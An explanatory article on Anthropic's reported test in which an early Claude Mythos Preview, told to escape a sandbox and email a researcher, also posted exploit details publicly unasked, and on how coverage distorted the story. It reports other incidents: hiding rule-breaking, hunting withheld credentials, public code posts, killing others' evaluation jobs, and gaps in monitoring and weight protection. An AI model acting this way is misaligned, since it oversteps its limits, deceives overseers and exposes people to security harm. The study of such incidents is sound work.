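# The Claude Mythos Preview sandbox email story and the ridicule it drew

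## The model, the sandbox and the April 2026 launch

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI assistants, announced the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. The technical document released with the announcement describes a test in which an early version of the model was told to escape a sealed test computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The researcher learned of the escape by email while eating a sandwich in a park.

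Much of the argument over this story depends on a few terms from computer security and AI testing, some of which have narrower meanings than they seem to.

### What a sandbox is for

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a program can reach. The idea is much older than today's AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Sandbox* includes a definition from 2000 that uses the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and usually could not access the visitor's files. Browsers still confine website code because users have little reason to trust it. Security researchers call getting past such limits a sandbox escape, a term they used long before anyone applied it to a language model.

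A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent, able to act on a computer, when other software runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Testers want to know what a model will do with that ability without risking a machine that holds anything valuable. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, explains the reasoning in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Nobody can predict very well which tools an agent will need or how skilled it will be, and the institute's main worry for now is that an agent will damage infrastructure by accident. It rates isolation separately for the tools a model gets, for the protection of the host machine, and for contact with other networks, including the internet, which is the part relevant to the email story.

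In the institute's set-up, the model runs outside the sandbox and a separate program passes its commands in. Anthropic also kept the model and the sandbox apart in its own test. When an agent "escapes" from such an arrangement, its commands can reach systems beyond the sandbox. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay on the same machine unless the agent also finds and copies them.

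Testers sometimes tell a model to escape its sandbox as an ordinary part of their work. The AI Security Institute does this more and more, because the ability to break out matters to its work on hacking and loss of control. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that outside testers did the same with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

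### Simulated users and the system card

A simulated user is a script or an AI that plays a person giving the model instructions during a test. *Petri* describes a free tool of this kind that Anthropic offers to other researchers. In it, an automated agent holds long conversations with the model under test, supplies the simulated users and the tools, and then scores what happened.

Anthropic's in-house version is larger, with 2,300 sessions per model built on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. One AI model, the "investigator", writes the user's messages, can invent tool results, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Another AI model then grades the behaviour on several dozen scales. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added the option of real tools on isolated sandbox computers, so that the model's actions had real effects and the investigator did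 not have to invent them. An investigator model, not an employee, wrote the instruction to escape during this kind of audit, but a human researcher was running the evaluation and received the model's email.

A known weakness of simulated tests is that the model may work out that it is being tested. Anthropic estimated from measurements of the model's internal activity that Mythos Preview considered this possibility, without mentioning it, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The company thought that rate was low enough to trust the overall findings. It was less satisfied with the realism of its automated audits, which could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behaviour tended to occur.

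These results appear in the Mythos Preview system card, which is about 245 pages long. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and known problems. Under its policies, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from all its models in periodic Risk Reports, and uses a card to explain how one new model changes that assessment. The card therefore covers both capability, what a model can do when told to, and propensity, what it tends to do without being told. The escape that the simulated user requested is mostly evidence of capability, and the unrequested posting is evidence of propensity.

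A card is also a company's account of its own product. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators, including METR and Epoch AI, and used their findings in its risk assessment, but it is the only source for many of the incidents in the card. Most of the results concern the final version of the model, but the email test involved an earlier one.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

Suppose a popular bicycle lock has a keyhole cut slightly too wide. The wide keyhole is a vulnerability, a weakness that does no harm until somebody uses it. Then somebody discovers that pushing in the barrel of a cheap pen and twisting it opens the lock every time. The pen trick is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the lock is meant to prevent. Until the manufacturer learns of the flaw, it is called a zero-day because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it, and careful owners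 are no safer than careless ones.

Anthropic used "zero-day" in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), for flaws that the software's developers had not known about. The official US definition, in NIST's *Zero Day Attack*, applies to the attack rather than the flaw and also covers hardware.

The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and that an attacker needs both. Mythos Preview improved most over its predecessor at exploiting flaws. On launch day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview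 did so 181 times.

In the version of the test described in Anthropic's card, almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the part of the browser under attack ran without Firefox's process sandbox and some of its other defences. The figure of 181 therefore doesn't mean 181 separate ways into somebody's computer. The improvement over the older model is still real. Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

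### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The company was nervous enough about the model to delay their access by 24 hours, which it had not done with any earlier model, while a team ran about a dozen quick checks for signs that the model might act against the company from inside its systems. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals. Anthropic later conceded that the checks had missed the most concerning behaviour, which it discovered only during monitored internal use. The version in the email test was one of those already in use inside the company.

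The public first heard of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in the business magazine *Fortune*, revealed that a draft announcement was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a small group of customers was already trying the model. The draft already included the plan to start with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code, and the security argument for doing so. It also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

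The formal announcement on 7 April introduced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic listed twelve founding organisations, including itself. The others were Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

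The partners were to look for and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a chunk of text roughly the size of a word.

Anthropic widened access over the following months. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 organisations would join the original fifty or so. On 6 October, it said that existing members would move into a larger scheme that offers qualifying security professionals Anthropic's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks.

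### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In the opening pages of the card, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skill, which is as useful for attacking software as for repairing it. Carlini and colleagues, who explain the reasoning more fully, expect tools like this to favour defenders in the long run, because defenders can find and fix flaws before a program ships. They note that earlier automated bug-finding tools raised similar fears and are now a standard part of defence. They worry more about the years before then, when attackers could gain the upper hand if developers release such models carelessly. They therefore wanted the people who maintain important software to have a head start before models of similar ability became common. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific motive in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.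 Their main concern in internal testing had been that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those into a complete one.

The danger Anthropic cited was that people would use the model to break into other people's systems. Its stated reason did not include the email story. Anthropic also assessed the model's own conduct. It rated the risk from that conduct as very low but higher than for earlier models, and urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. It considered that risk manageable and gave the partners access.

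Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold the model back, either. In a footnote to the card, the company stated that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, Anthropic considered risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and the automation of research. Hacking was not a separate item, and Anthropic concluded overall that catastrophic risks remained low.

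So withholding the model was a judgement call, and outsiders had limited means of checking it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie welcomed the restraint but objected that Anthropic had published the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms. Because the decision was at Anthropic's discretion, it was also easier to read as a sales tactic, and some people did. Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but eventually wanted to sell models of the same class after trying out new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

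The launch met both alarm and disbelief: that same Tuesday the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's leaders to discuss the risk to banks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), while Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column that took the danger seriously, acknowledged that warnings of this sort can look like marketing. Most of the coverage dealt with the model's hacking ability, as the editors of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) noted. The best-known detail of the card itself, though, was the email in the park, which Futurism passed on to its readers, sandwich included, and which a Substack essay mocked under the title *The Anthropic scam?*

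## What Anthropic reported, step by step

Anthropic published the email story as a single bullet point on page 55 of the system card. It has seven sentences, about 150 words in all, and two footnotes. Anthropic is the only source for what happened in the test, so small points of wording matter more than usual.

The bullet point comes near the start of the chapter on alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour follows what its makers intend. Anthropic opened that chapter by saying that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger overall by taking them on harder climbs in more dangerous places. Likewise, a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and its methods are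 harder for users to follow. People also give it more freedom and check on it less. Anthropic then listed incidents to show what it was worried about, starting with the sandbox test.

### The sequence of events

In the test, Anthropic gave an early version of the model a secured computer that could reach only a few approved services. The simulated user told the model to try to escape from that computer and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. Anthropic reported that the model succeeded, and said this showed a potentially dangerous ability to get around its safeguards.

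The model built a "moderately sophisticated" multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access. Anthropic's sentences come in a confusing order, so it is not entirely clear whether the simulated user had also requested this step.

Next, the model emailed the researcher, as the user had requested. The footnote about the sandwich describes this email as "unexpected". It could have surprised the researcher because the request came from the investigator model, in a session the researcher was presumably not watching. Anthropic mentioned no alarm before the email arrived. The company acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document on the danger from the model's own conduct, that its main automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations. The researcher may therefore have learned of the escape only because the model had been told to report it.

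Anthropic did not name the researcher. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the card, thezvi identified him as Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at the company, and cited Twitter as the source.

The model also posted details of its exploit on several websites, which Anthropic described as hard to find but technically public. The posting is the only step that Anthropic explicitly called "unasked-for", and the company interpreted it as an effort to demonstrate success. Anthropic did not say whether the model posted before or after sending the email.

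Anthropic titled the bullet point "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape", so it treated the leak, not the escape, as the misconduct. The editors of the AI Incident Database likewise counted only the unrequested posting as an incident. They excluded the escape, the email and any later misuse of the posted details, of which they had no evidence.

### Did the user request the internet access?

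Anthropic wrote that the model succeeded and then took "additional, more concerning actions". The first action Anthropic described after that was the internet exploit. Read literally, this means the model had already escaped when it decided on its own to break through to the open internet. Futurism told the story in roughly that way. On this reading, the model took two important steps that nobody requested.

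The literal reading has a problem, though. The model could not have completed the second part of its task until it sent the message, which Anthropic placed after the internet exploit. Either "succeeded" refers only to leaving the sandbox, or the later sentences explain how the model did what the user had asked. The second possibility makes more practical sense, because a computer that can reach only a few approved services usually can't email somebody in a park. The model probably needed wider access to deliver the message, although one of the approved services, which Anthropic did not list, might have been able to carry it.

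A passage eleven pages later supports this interpretation. Anthropic discussed some cases from training in which the model got round network restrictions, and noted that the technique matched "the sandbox-escape incident" from its automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model had explicitly asked for such a bypass. That incident is almost certainly the email test. If so, the simulated user did ask for a way round the network restrictions, and the posting was the only important step the model added. The AI Incident Database's summary also describes the model as having been instructed to get past the sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher.

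The literal reading makes the model look much more wilful. It would also make the exploit evidence of what the model is inclined to do, as well as what it can do.

### What "reckless" and "containment" mean here

Anthropic said the incidents on its list generally involved "reckless" measures. It explained in a footnote that it used "recklessness" as loose shorthand for cases where a model appears to ignore stated or common-sense safety limits. It did not mean to imply anything about the model's reasoning or assessment of the risk.

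Anthropic's use of "reckless" is weaker than the everyday meaning, which usually implies knowing the risk. It leaves open whether the model recognised that it should not publish the exploit. In some other incidents, when early versions tried to hide rule-breaking, their internal activity showed patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, and Anthropic concluded that those versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. The account of the email test includes no such measurement.

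In another footnote, Anthropic wrote that the incident did not demonstrate a full escape from containment. The model did not show that it could reach any of Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, which it would need to operate independently of the company.

In the risk update, Anthropic described protections for the model's weights. Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems would make copying several terabytes of weights slow and easier to notice, and a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. But the company counted these protections and its monitoring together as only a "weak" factor in keeping a model from copying itself out. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to do so, and on its view that the stakes would be limited if the model did. During the checks before internal release, an early version had refused to help steal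 weights even when testers pressed it.

The footnote is limited evidence of what the model could have done if it had tried to reach its weights or Anthropic's internal systems. The model did not reach them in this session, but as Anthropic summarised the instruction, the simulated user had not asked it to. Anthropic was right to write "in this test", because elsewhere on the same list it reported that early versions did get hold of things inside the company that they were not supposed to have.

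### The other incidents on the list

Anthropic listed four other kinds of incident alongside the email test:

- **Concealment.** In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it, in one case by making sure that an answer they had obtained by a forbidden method did not look too accurate.
- **Credential searches.** Early versions looked through low-level data on running programs for login credentials, and several times obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for its messaging services.
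- **A public code post.** While preparing some code for an employee, an early version put it on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub, which the employee had not intended.
- **Stopped evaluation jobs.** When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

In these four cases, as Anthropic described them, nobody had asked the model to break out of anything, so they are better evidence of what the model is inclined to do than most of the email story. The exception in the email story is the unrequested posting, which closely resembles the GitHub incident. Both times, an early version put technical material on a public page without permission.

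Publishing the exploit was a more serious form of a behaviour that continued in the final model. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reported that both early and final versions very occasionally used outside web services to show confidential information to employees, creating pages that outsiders could also open. This happened in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses in monitored internal use. The company saw no malicious intent in the records and added safeguards to reduce the behaviour.

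### How Anthropic interpreted the incidents

Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying, at least loosely, to complete the tasks users gave it, but by means the users did not want. It did not think the model was pursuing an unrelated hidden goal, or that any version it had tested would try to undermine its safeguards more generally.

This explanation fits most of the list well. A model that lacks access it needs might look for credentials, and a model trying to end one job quickly might end too many. In the risk update, Anthropic described the general pattern in those terms, saying that the model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past technical obstacles.

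The explanation fits the unrequested posts less well, because no obstacle remained. The simulated user wanted an escape and a message, and neither required public posts. Anthropic suggested that the model wanted to demonstrate its success, but this connects the posts to the task only loosely, and the company did not publish the evidence for that motive. An over-eager attempt to prove that the job was done is still a simpler explanation than a secret plan, especially since the model also reported itself to the researcher.

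The posts could have caused harm even if they were well intentioned. In the same document, Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that the worst cases of this behaviour could do serious damage as a side effect, for example by getting round a security measure in a way that left a permanent weakness. A public description of a working exploit could have a similar effect if an attacker found it before Anthropic fixed the problem. The company did not say how quickly it fixed it.

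Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, and all the most severe, involved early versions of the model. The email test took place during an evaluation, so it is not clear whether the company included it in that count. Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, and considered the final version greatly improved. But it wrote that the tendencies did not seem completely absent, and that the final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

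The improvement is hard to verify from outside. thezvi gave three possible explanations for why Anthropic no longer saw severe misbehaviour: the model may have improved, it may have recognised that misbehaving would not benefit it in the cases people looked at, or it may still have been misbehaving without anyone noticing. thezvi broadly accepted Anthropic's assessment, but with less confidence than the company had. Anthropic's current automated monitor can also miss this kind of behaviour. In a test on seven internal records that the company had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk, it flagged five, though seven cases are too few for a reliable rate.

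At least one employee who worked on the card thought it could have been blunter. thezvi reproduced an exchange between Drake Thomas of Anthropic and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Soares accused the company of training away the visible warning signs and then declaring the model aligned. Thomas disagreed with parts of this, and thought the card had been fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. But he was not completely happy with the final language, and had wanted readers to come away worried about the model's behaviour and slightly more worried about how badly safety processes were failing in 2026. He said he had only a small part in the card's overall message.

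### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not publish a transcript of the test. It paraphrased the instruction to escape and did not quote the email. It did not identify the flaws the model exploited or the websites where the model posted the details, and it did not say whether anyone else read those posts before the company dealt with them.

Security is an obvious reason to keep the flaws and the websites secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the instruction and the email. The instruction matters most. If the simulated user had asked the model to prove that it had got out, publishing the exploit would still have been a bad way to do it, but it would look more like a clumsy response to a request than the model's own idea. Anthropic said the posting was unasked for, and readers have to take its word for that.

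The date of the test is also missing. It probably took place in the six weeks before the card came out, because staff were already using the version tested, and their access began on 24 February. The AI Incident Database gives 7 April as the date of the incident, but that is the day Anthropic disclosed it.

In the risk update, Anthropic cited the email test when it acknowledged that its sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in ways that a model as skilled as Mythos Preview could exploit. This is the closest it came to naming the flaw. It suggests that the company had made a mistake in setting up the test computer, rather than that the model had found an unknown hole in widely used software, but Anthropic did not say so directly. It had begun using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and expected that the model would then be "somewhat likely" to fail if it tried to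 break out. Anthropic removed part of the passage from the public version, saying it did so to protect intellectual property.

The document also describes two kinds of computer that Anthropic used in these audits. One was a simple Linux desktop, and the other was for programming sessions, which could include copies of the company's real internal code. Anthropic did not say which kind the model escaped from. A route to the open internet would have been more dangerous if the machine held real code.

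A transcript probably exists, since Anthropic keeps logs of most evaluation sessions. The company also said that after discovering behaviour like this, staff normally report it on an internal messaging channel and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They may then reverse the consequences, look for similar cases, fix the security problem and change how they train the model. Reversing the consequences would presumably include taking down the posts, but Anthropic did not say what it did in this case.

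Anthropic revised the risk update on 10 April. The four changes it listed were clarifications about future risks and its testing methods, along with new page numbers, and none concerned the sandbox passage.

Anthropic's later system cards contain more evidence of the general pattern. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line as it did so. The account of the email test includes no evidence of this kind. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described that model as its most aligned so far on the automated behavioural audit, but reported that it had still caught occasional attempts to get round network restrictions or the company's safety filters while monitoring internal use.

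## How the story changed in retelling

Most people probably came across the email story in headlines, newsletters and social media posts, which often had room for only part of it, rather than on page 55 of the card, a long technical document. The blogger dadaam, in *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, guessed that almost nobody would open the card and noted that the story had "kinda exploded on social media", where people tended to exaggerate how serious it was.

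### The missing instruction

The omission that changed the story most was Anthropic's statement that a simulated user had told the model to escape and message the researcher. Without it, a test of the model's abilities looks like evidence of what it does on its own initiative.

An article on the news portal of the Chinese internet company NetEase contradicted the card by claiming that the researchers expected the model to stay put and that "No one told it to do this." The writer then complained that Anthropic had not explained how the model came up with an escape plan without instructions. The article ends with the researcher finishing lunch to find "a security team with questions", though Anthropic's account of the test mentions no security team. The trade site Cybersecurity News also reported that the model had escaped, got online and emailed the researcher without instructions.

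The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) is less blatant. It correctly reports that nobody asked for the public posts, but never mentions that the simulated user had asked for the rest, so a reader would naturally assume the whole episode was the model's idea. The article also says Anthropic blamed a lack of "adequate goal constraints", when the company explained in the card that the model had been trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as if he were commenting on the incident, although his words were about AI and internet security in general.

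The omitted instruction also weakens the article's main argument. The Next Web compared the launch with 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse that turned out to be overstated. It argued that Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic had documented something the model did, whereas OpenAI had only predicted what people might do with GPT-2. Most of that contrast disappears because Mythos Preview was told to break out. Its escape mainly shows what it can do for somebody who asks, which is much closer to the old worry about misuse, and only the posts it made without being asked support the distinction.

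Some of the shortening may have started close to Anthropic. NextDraft's newsletter item *Modern Mythos* quoted *The Atlantic*'s summary of an X post by Sam Bowman, the researcher who received the email. According to the summary, the model broke out of the sandbox, reached the internet and emailed Bowman while he was eating a sandwich in the park. The quoted passage leaves out the instruction, which would have made the model look better, and the public posts, which would have made it look worse.

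A headline can also mislead when the article does not. On Lemmy, a link-sharing forum, the user return2ozma posted a Business Insider story headlined *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release*. The headline goes on to say that the model "broke containment during testing", but doesn't mention any instruction to do so. Another user quoted a line from the article about the model's ability to follow instructions "that encouraged it to break out".

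Other writers kept the instruction to escape, and their versions were no less vivid. Landymore's *Futurism* article, *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, left the instruction out of its headline but reported both the simulated user's request and the unrequested posting. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced the episode as proof that a model escaping containment was more than speculation. It included the sandwich, the park and the lunch break, and also said that a simulated user had told the model to try to escape.

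### The escape as the reason for withholding the model

The Next Web's full headline says the model escaped and emailed a researcher, "so the company won't release it". ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts Public Access to AI Model Mythos After "Laboratory Escape"* makes the same claim more weakly, since "after" suggests a cause without asserting one. Daily AI Bites' *Claude Mythos ESCAPED*, a much more excitable piece, said the model was too dangerous to release "because it already escaped".

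Anthropic's stated reason for the decision was the model's skill at hacking, and thezvi read it the same way. The articles in The Next Web and ForkLog were closer to this explanation than their headlines were. The Next Web spent most of its article on the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, and ForkLog cited "significant security risks" in its opening line.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* is a careful account that names Bowman, includes the instruction and explains the hacking results well. But it blurs the reason the model was withheld by reporting that "incidents like Bowman's", together with the hacking skill, had worried Anthropic into the decision. There is some basis for this, because Anthropic did warn its partners about reckless behaviour, though it still gave them access. Later, the article suggests the same link more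 cautiously, with a "perhaps".

Mistaking the escape for the reason the model was held back makes the story easier to attack, because critics can seem to refute that reason by pointing out that a user requested the escape. The hacking results would be just as worrying without the email test.

### Bragging, film characters and a park booking

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* turned the email into a boast, and the rest of its headline says the model "Bragged About It To Researcher As He Ate Sandwich". The article quotes five sentences from the card but leaves out the sentence just before them, which contains the instruction. The quoted passage includes "as requested", so a careful reader could tell that someone had requested the email, but not who or what else they had asked for. Citing Axios, the article also says the model attacked another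 AI "in an act of revenge" for rejecting its work.

Anthropic's suggestion of something like showing off referred to the posts. The company did not publish the email, so the card gives no basis for calling the email's tone boastful. The AI Commons, whose essay makes fun of the drama, also gave the text of the email as "I'm out", which appears nowhere in Anthropic's account.

Startups Nations' *Ava Got Out. So Did Mythos* (2026), a column by Chris Knight of Grit Daily, added more fiction to the story. Knight compared the model to Ava, the humanoid AI in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, who manipulates the programmer evaluating her to escape her glass room. In Knight's reading, Ava had planned her escape all along. The comparison reverses what happened in the email test, where the idea of escaping came from the simulated user. Knight mentioned this, giving the model's task as "escape. Send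 proof.", but also claimed that the model "wanted to be known", a motive well beyond anything Anthropic reported.

"Send proof" is a small but important change. In Anthropic's account, the user asked for a message, and the model tried to demonstrate its success without being asked. The AI Commons made a similar change for the opposite purpose, writing that Anthropic had explicitly told the model to find ways to demonstrate its success. Knight still treated the posts as something nobody had asked for, while the supposed instruction in The AI Commons essay makes them look almost like part of the assignment.

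The oddest version is in *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, by the AI software company Vellum, which splits the episode into two incidents. The first is a reasonably accurate summary of the sandbox escape, including the instruction the model was given. In the second, "The Sandwich Park Email", the model helps plan an event and writes to a real park's administration office to reserve space. Daily AI Bites wrote in its headline that the model sent "Emails From a Park".

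| Outlet | What it published | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| NetEase | "No one told it to do this" | A simulated user told the model to escape and message the researcher |
| The Next Web | The model escaped, "so the company won't release it" | The decision was largely due to the model's hacking skill |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | The model emailed the researcher to brag | The model notified the researcher "as requested" |
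| Business Insider's headline, shared by return2ozma | The model "broke containment" | The test did not show the model "fully escaping containment" |
| Startups Nations | The model "wanted to be known" | The posts were an effort to demonstrate success, and the company saw no hidden goal |
| Vellum | The model emailed a park's office to book space | The researcher was in a park when the email arrived |
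| The AI Commons | Anthropic told the model to find ways to demonstrate its success | The effort to demonstrate success was "unasked-for" |
| Landymore | A simulated user requested the escape and the message, but not the posts | The same |

### What Anthropic's wording made easy

Anthropic stated the instruction plainly, and anyone who read the whole bullet point would have seen it. But the passage makes several of these mistakes easy to make.

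The user had asked for the email, but Anthropic described it after announcing "additional, more concerning actions". A reader who missed the words "as requested" in the middle of a sentence would think the email was one of the actions that alarmed the company.

The footnote about the sandwich then calls the same email "unexpected". Both descriptions can be true, but on its own, "unexpected email from the model" suggests that nobody asked for the email. The footnote is also the most vivid sentence in the passage and makes sense without the rest, so it was likely to be quoted alone. Landymore's article puts it directly under the headline and Knight's column sets it apart as a quotation, though both also mention the instruction. The footnote's grammar is also slightly loose, and a hasty reader could think the model was the one in the park, which may be how Daily AI Bites arrived at its headline.

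Anthropic described the escape in the main text and put only the sandwich detail in a footnote. But the footnote also made Anthropic look as if it were hiding the incident. Knight wrote that the researcher had mentioned the escape in a footnote, and repeated "A footnote" on its own line. dadaam described the sandwich sentence as "buried".

A more important qualification, that the model had not shown it could fully escape containment, did appear in a footnote. The main text describes an escape from a "secure container", so a headline writer could understandably conclude that the model "broke containment". dadaam had read the footnote and explained that the model's weights were on a separate system, but still wrote that the model had demonstrated "containment escape". dadaam's post also calls the email the moment when Anthropic's researchers realised how dangerous the model was, but the card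 does not single it out that way.

"Bragging" departs less from the original account than it first appears to, because Anthropic itself had guessed at a motive for the posts. Writers added pride to that motive, and the Daily Caller also attributed it to the email instead of the posts.

Anthropic published the card on the day it announced it was withholding the model, and followed the list of incidents with a warning to the partners who would use the model. Somebody skimming the card could easily conclude that Anthropic withheld the model because of the incidents.

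### Which version the critics were answering

The AI Commons wrote its essay in reply to an unnamed "post", which said that the model had broken out of prison and emailed its jailer. The post also warned readers about their search histories, Reddit conversations and cryptocurrency wallets. The AI Commons objected that Anthropic had given the model a sandbox and told it to try to get out and report back. This is a fair correction of the post, but Anthropic had already published more or less the same account, so it doesn't show that the company concealed anything. The essay nevertheless moves from the post's exaggerations to Anthropic's motives, as if the company had written the post.

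In a 154-comment Lemmy thread that return2ozma started under the Business Insider headline, one reader insisted that the model had not broken out of any sandbox, and that its makers had trained it on "BSD vulnerabilities" and told it what to look for. The reader seems to have confused the email test with a different result from the launch, a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD. The reply just quoted the article.

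The order in which people learned the facts probably mattered. People who first heard that the model broke out unprompted would see the instruction as an embarrassing secret that a critic had uncovered. Anyone who started with the card would have known about it from the beginning, and could still distrust the company. Landymore, who reported the instruction accurately, wrote that the restricted launch could be responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver". A person could have that suspicion about why Anthropic publicised the model's dangers without being mistaken about what happened in the test.

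Both sides gave the unrequested posting less attention than it deserved. The passage NextDraft quoted omits it, and The AI Commons conceded that it was "more interesting" than the email but explained it away with an instruction that Anthropic never reported. Yet the AI Incident Database recorded only this part of the episode.

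## "The Anthropic scam?" and other mockery

The AI Commons published *The Anthropic scam?*, an essay of fewer than 800 words, on Substack. Its subtitle jokes about an AI passing off a "Sandwich‑Time Email" as a jailbreak. The essay is undated, but it repeats details that Anthropic first published on 7 April 2026, so it can't be older than that.

The essay probably had few readers. The a.i.commons' *Toolkit Modules*, an index of the group's Substack posts, lists twelve from December 2025 and January 2026, each with three reactions or fewer. This essay could have done much better than those posts, but there is no sign that it did. It is still useful because it argues at some length for claims that other people only joked about.

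### A critic that likes AI

In its manifesto, *The Next Intelligence*, the AI Commons calls itself "a human-AI council" and describes a man named Neil who has been writing long political essays with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Several older posts on the group's Substack credit Grok or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The group signed the essay about Mythos Preview "From the AI Commons collaboration" and named no writer, so an AI model may have drafted some of it.

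That shows this critic isn't hostile to AI as such, though it doesn't affect whether the arguments are right. The group wants people to run AI models on their own computers where they can, and objects to companies renting out access to intelligence.

The essay is hard to follow without some of the group's private vocabulary. It accuses Anthropic of following "the Achiever's playbook" but never explains who the Achiever is. *Stealing the Weapon*, a fundraising appeal by the AI Commons and EAARTHNET, traces the term to the psychologist Susanne Cook-Greuter, who divides adult development into stages. It uses "Achiever" to mean someone rational and competitive who treats life as a contest that somebody else has to lose. "Enclosure", another favourite word, compares technology companies to the English landlords who fenced off shared pasture in the eighteenth century.

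In *ON THE BULLSHIT OF AI BACKLASH*, posted on a sister site on 9 March, a month before the launch, the EAARTHNET team (2026) had already called AI hype and fearmongering a "smokescreen" for enclosure. This theory predates the email story and could still be correct, but because it treats every frightening announcement as a smokescreen, one more such announcement adds little support for it.

### From a test to a scam

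The AI Commons began with a better summary of the test than several news reports gave. It included the instruction to get out and report back, the escape, the email and the public posts, which it called "unprompted". The group concluded that the model was clever software that had done what Anthropic asked, "and a little more". Despite the title, it did not accuse Anthropic of inventing anything.

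It then discussed the unnamed post about a prison break and argued that a successful test had been retold as a jailbreak. "Jailbreak" was a poor word choice, because in AI it usually means a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its own rules. Anthropic had called the episode a sandbox escape.

Finally, the group argued that the resulting fear served Project Glasswing, which it called a "competitive moat" and a "cartel". This claim about Anthropic's motives could be true even if the essay got every detail of the test wrong.

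The word "scam" is odd here because the group believes Mythos Preview works. Its essay called the model "the most powerful vulnerability‑hunting tool ever created" and complained that a few large companies would control it.

The group also contradicted its own summary. Near the start it wrote that the model had "escaped the sandbox", but in the last lines it wrote, "The AI did not escape. It was let out, on a leash". The leash is the wrong image, because a person holding a leash knows where the dog is, and the researcher learned where the model had got to from the model's own email.

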